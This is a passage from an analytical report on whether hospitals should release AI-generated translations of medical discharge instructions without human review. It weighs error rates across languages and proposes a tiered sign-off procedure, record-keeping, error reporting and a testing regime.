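With Seattle's Spanish results, this holds as long as the harm from a faulty translation is less than about three times the benefit of a sound one. With the Somali results, the harm must be less than about 3% of the benefit. Nobody has measured either the harm or the benefit. Many faulty translations would still help, since a sheet with one confusing sentence about a follow-up visit may still give the correct dose and warning signs. Others could be far worse than no translation, like the one in which an instruction to avoid Coumadin became an instruction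 to avoid soybean.

Supporters of release can add that some families given an English sheet will put it through a translation app on their phone, without the hospital's glossary or checks. The pilot study also provides weak evidence of benefit, since patients who received Claude's Spanish translations understood the return precautions somewhat better.

Opponents of releasing unreviewed translations argue, reasonably, that a hospital's name on a sheet gives people a reason to trust it. A family that can't read English knows it needs help with an English sheet, but may not realize that a fluent Spanish translation contains errors. Wu and colleagues call for human oversight even though ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations in their small test. Brewster and colleagues would allow fully automatic translation only for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, and only in languages that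 meet strict standards. Cheap, unreviewed translations could also reduce the pressure on hospitals to hire translators, especially for languages that machines translate badly.

Professionals can translate templates in advance, so delay is a problem mainly for text that a clinician writes for one patient. In that case, an interpreter can go through the critical details with the patient before they leave, while a translator post-edits the text.

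Releasing the text first and checking it later is risky because the hospital may not reach every family with a correction. In the Claude pilot, researchers managed to interview only 43 of their 65 patients in the eight days after discharge. If a hospital's correction calls reached the same share of families, about a third would keep following the uncorrected sheet.

Releasing a Spanish translation without human review looks defensible when a local test has gone well and the family would otherwise get no translation, but the rule forbids this for most medical instructions in American hospitals. The Seattle figures do not support unreviewed release for a language like Somali.

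Even a perfect translation can't supply instructions that are missing from the source either. In *Unveiling the gaps*, 91% of English speakers' discharge documents included return precautions, which tell patients when to come back, compared with 61% of those for patients who preferred another language.

### A release procedure

The procedure below follows from the evidence on errors and review, but no study has evaluated it as a whole. In the procedure, "tested" means that the hospital has checked its own system in the relevant language, on the kind of text the hospital uses.

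| Text | Language | Who signs | Release before review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Tested | Head of language services, once for the system | Yes, with a warning about possible errors |
| Standard leaflet or template | Any | Clinician and translator, once per version | No |
| Individual discharge or medicine instructions | Tested, with good results | Clinician for the source, translator for the post-edited text | Only in an emergency |
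| Individual discharge or medicine instructions | Untested, or tested with poor results | Clinician for the source, translator for a new translation | No, an interpreter explains the English |
| Consent form | Any except English | Clinician and translator, then the clinician who obtains consent with an interpreter | No |
| Urgent public warning | Tested | Translator for the template in advance, duty officer for the details | Yes for approved templates, with free text checked immediately afterward |
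| Plain-English version | English | Clinician who compares it with the source | No |

Even an appointment reminder contains critical details, so software should copy the date, time and place from the booking system instead of letting a model write them. For everything else, the clinician signs the source and the list of critical details, and the translator signs to confirm that the translation preserves each detail. Either can stop the release. If a detail is still in doubt when the patient has to leave, an interpreter should explain it in person or by telephone. The sheet should omit the doubtful sentence only if it tells the patient clearly that something is missing.

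The hospital should keep these records for each text:

- the source and its list of critical details
- the system, its version if known, the prompt and the date
- the unedited output
- the final text that the reader received
- the names and qualifications of the people who signed
- any flags they dismissed, with the reason

If the unedited output is kept, a second translator could compare a sample of drafts and final texts with their sources every month and count the errors reviewers missed. In the pediatric trial, this kind of comparison exposed the wrong abbreviations, which would not have been visible in a count of edits. Keeping the final text matters too, as the Kansas court found when it tried to establish what the driver had read on the trooper's laptop.

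Readers need an easy way to report a problem. Each sheet should carry a reference number and a telephone number, and invite readers in their language to call about anything that seems odd. The person who answers needs access to an interpreter and the authority to get an urgent correction from a clinician. If a faulty sentence came from a template or a store of approved translations, the hospital must also find everyone else who received it. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, Section 1557 already requires American health organizations with 15 or more employees to have a coordinator and a grievance procedure. These organizations could route error reports through the same office. A low number of reports would not prove that the translations are good, since readers rarely notice omissions.

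The hospital should test the system again whenever the model, prompt, glossary or settings change. Brewster and colleagues' results, for example, apply to a single version of ChatGPT-4o with one short prompt. Some translation services change without notice, so the hospital should also run a fixed set of old instructions through the system every month. If a critical detail comes out differently, a translator should look at it before anyone uses the system again.

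The size of the full test depends on whether translators will review the text before release. If testers find no errors in n sections, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. To show that fewer than 1.2% of sections contain a clinically impactful error, testers would therefore need to check about 250 sections and find none. At seven minutes each, roughly the time post-editing took, that is about 29 hours of a translator's work per language. A test of this size makes sense before a hospital releases text without review. If translators correct every draft, a smaller test is enough to begin with, because their corrections show how well the system is working. If they start finding more critical errors after an update, the hospital should go back to the previous version or to translation from scratch until it knows why.
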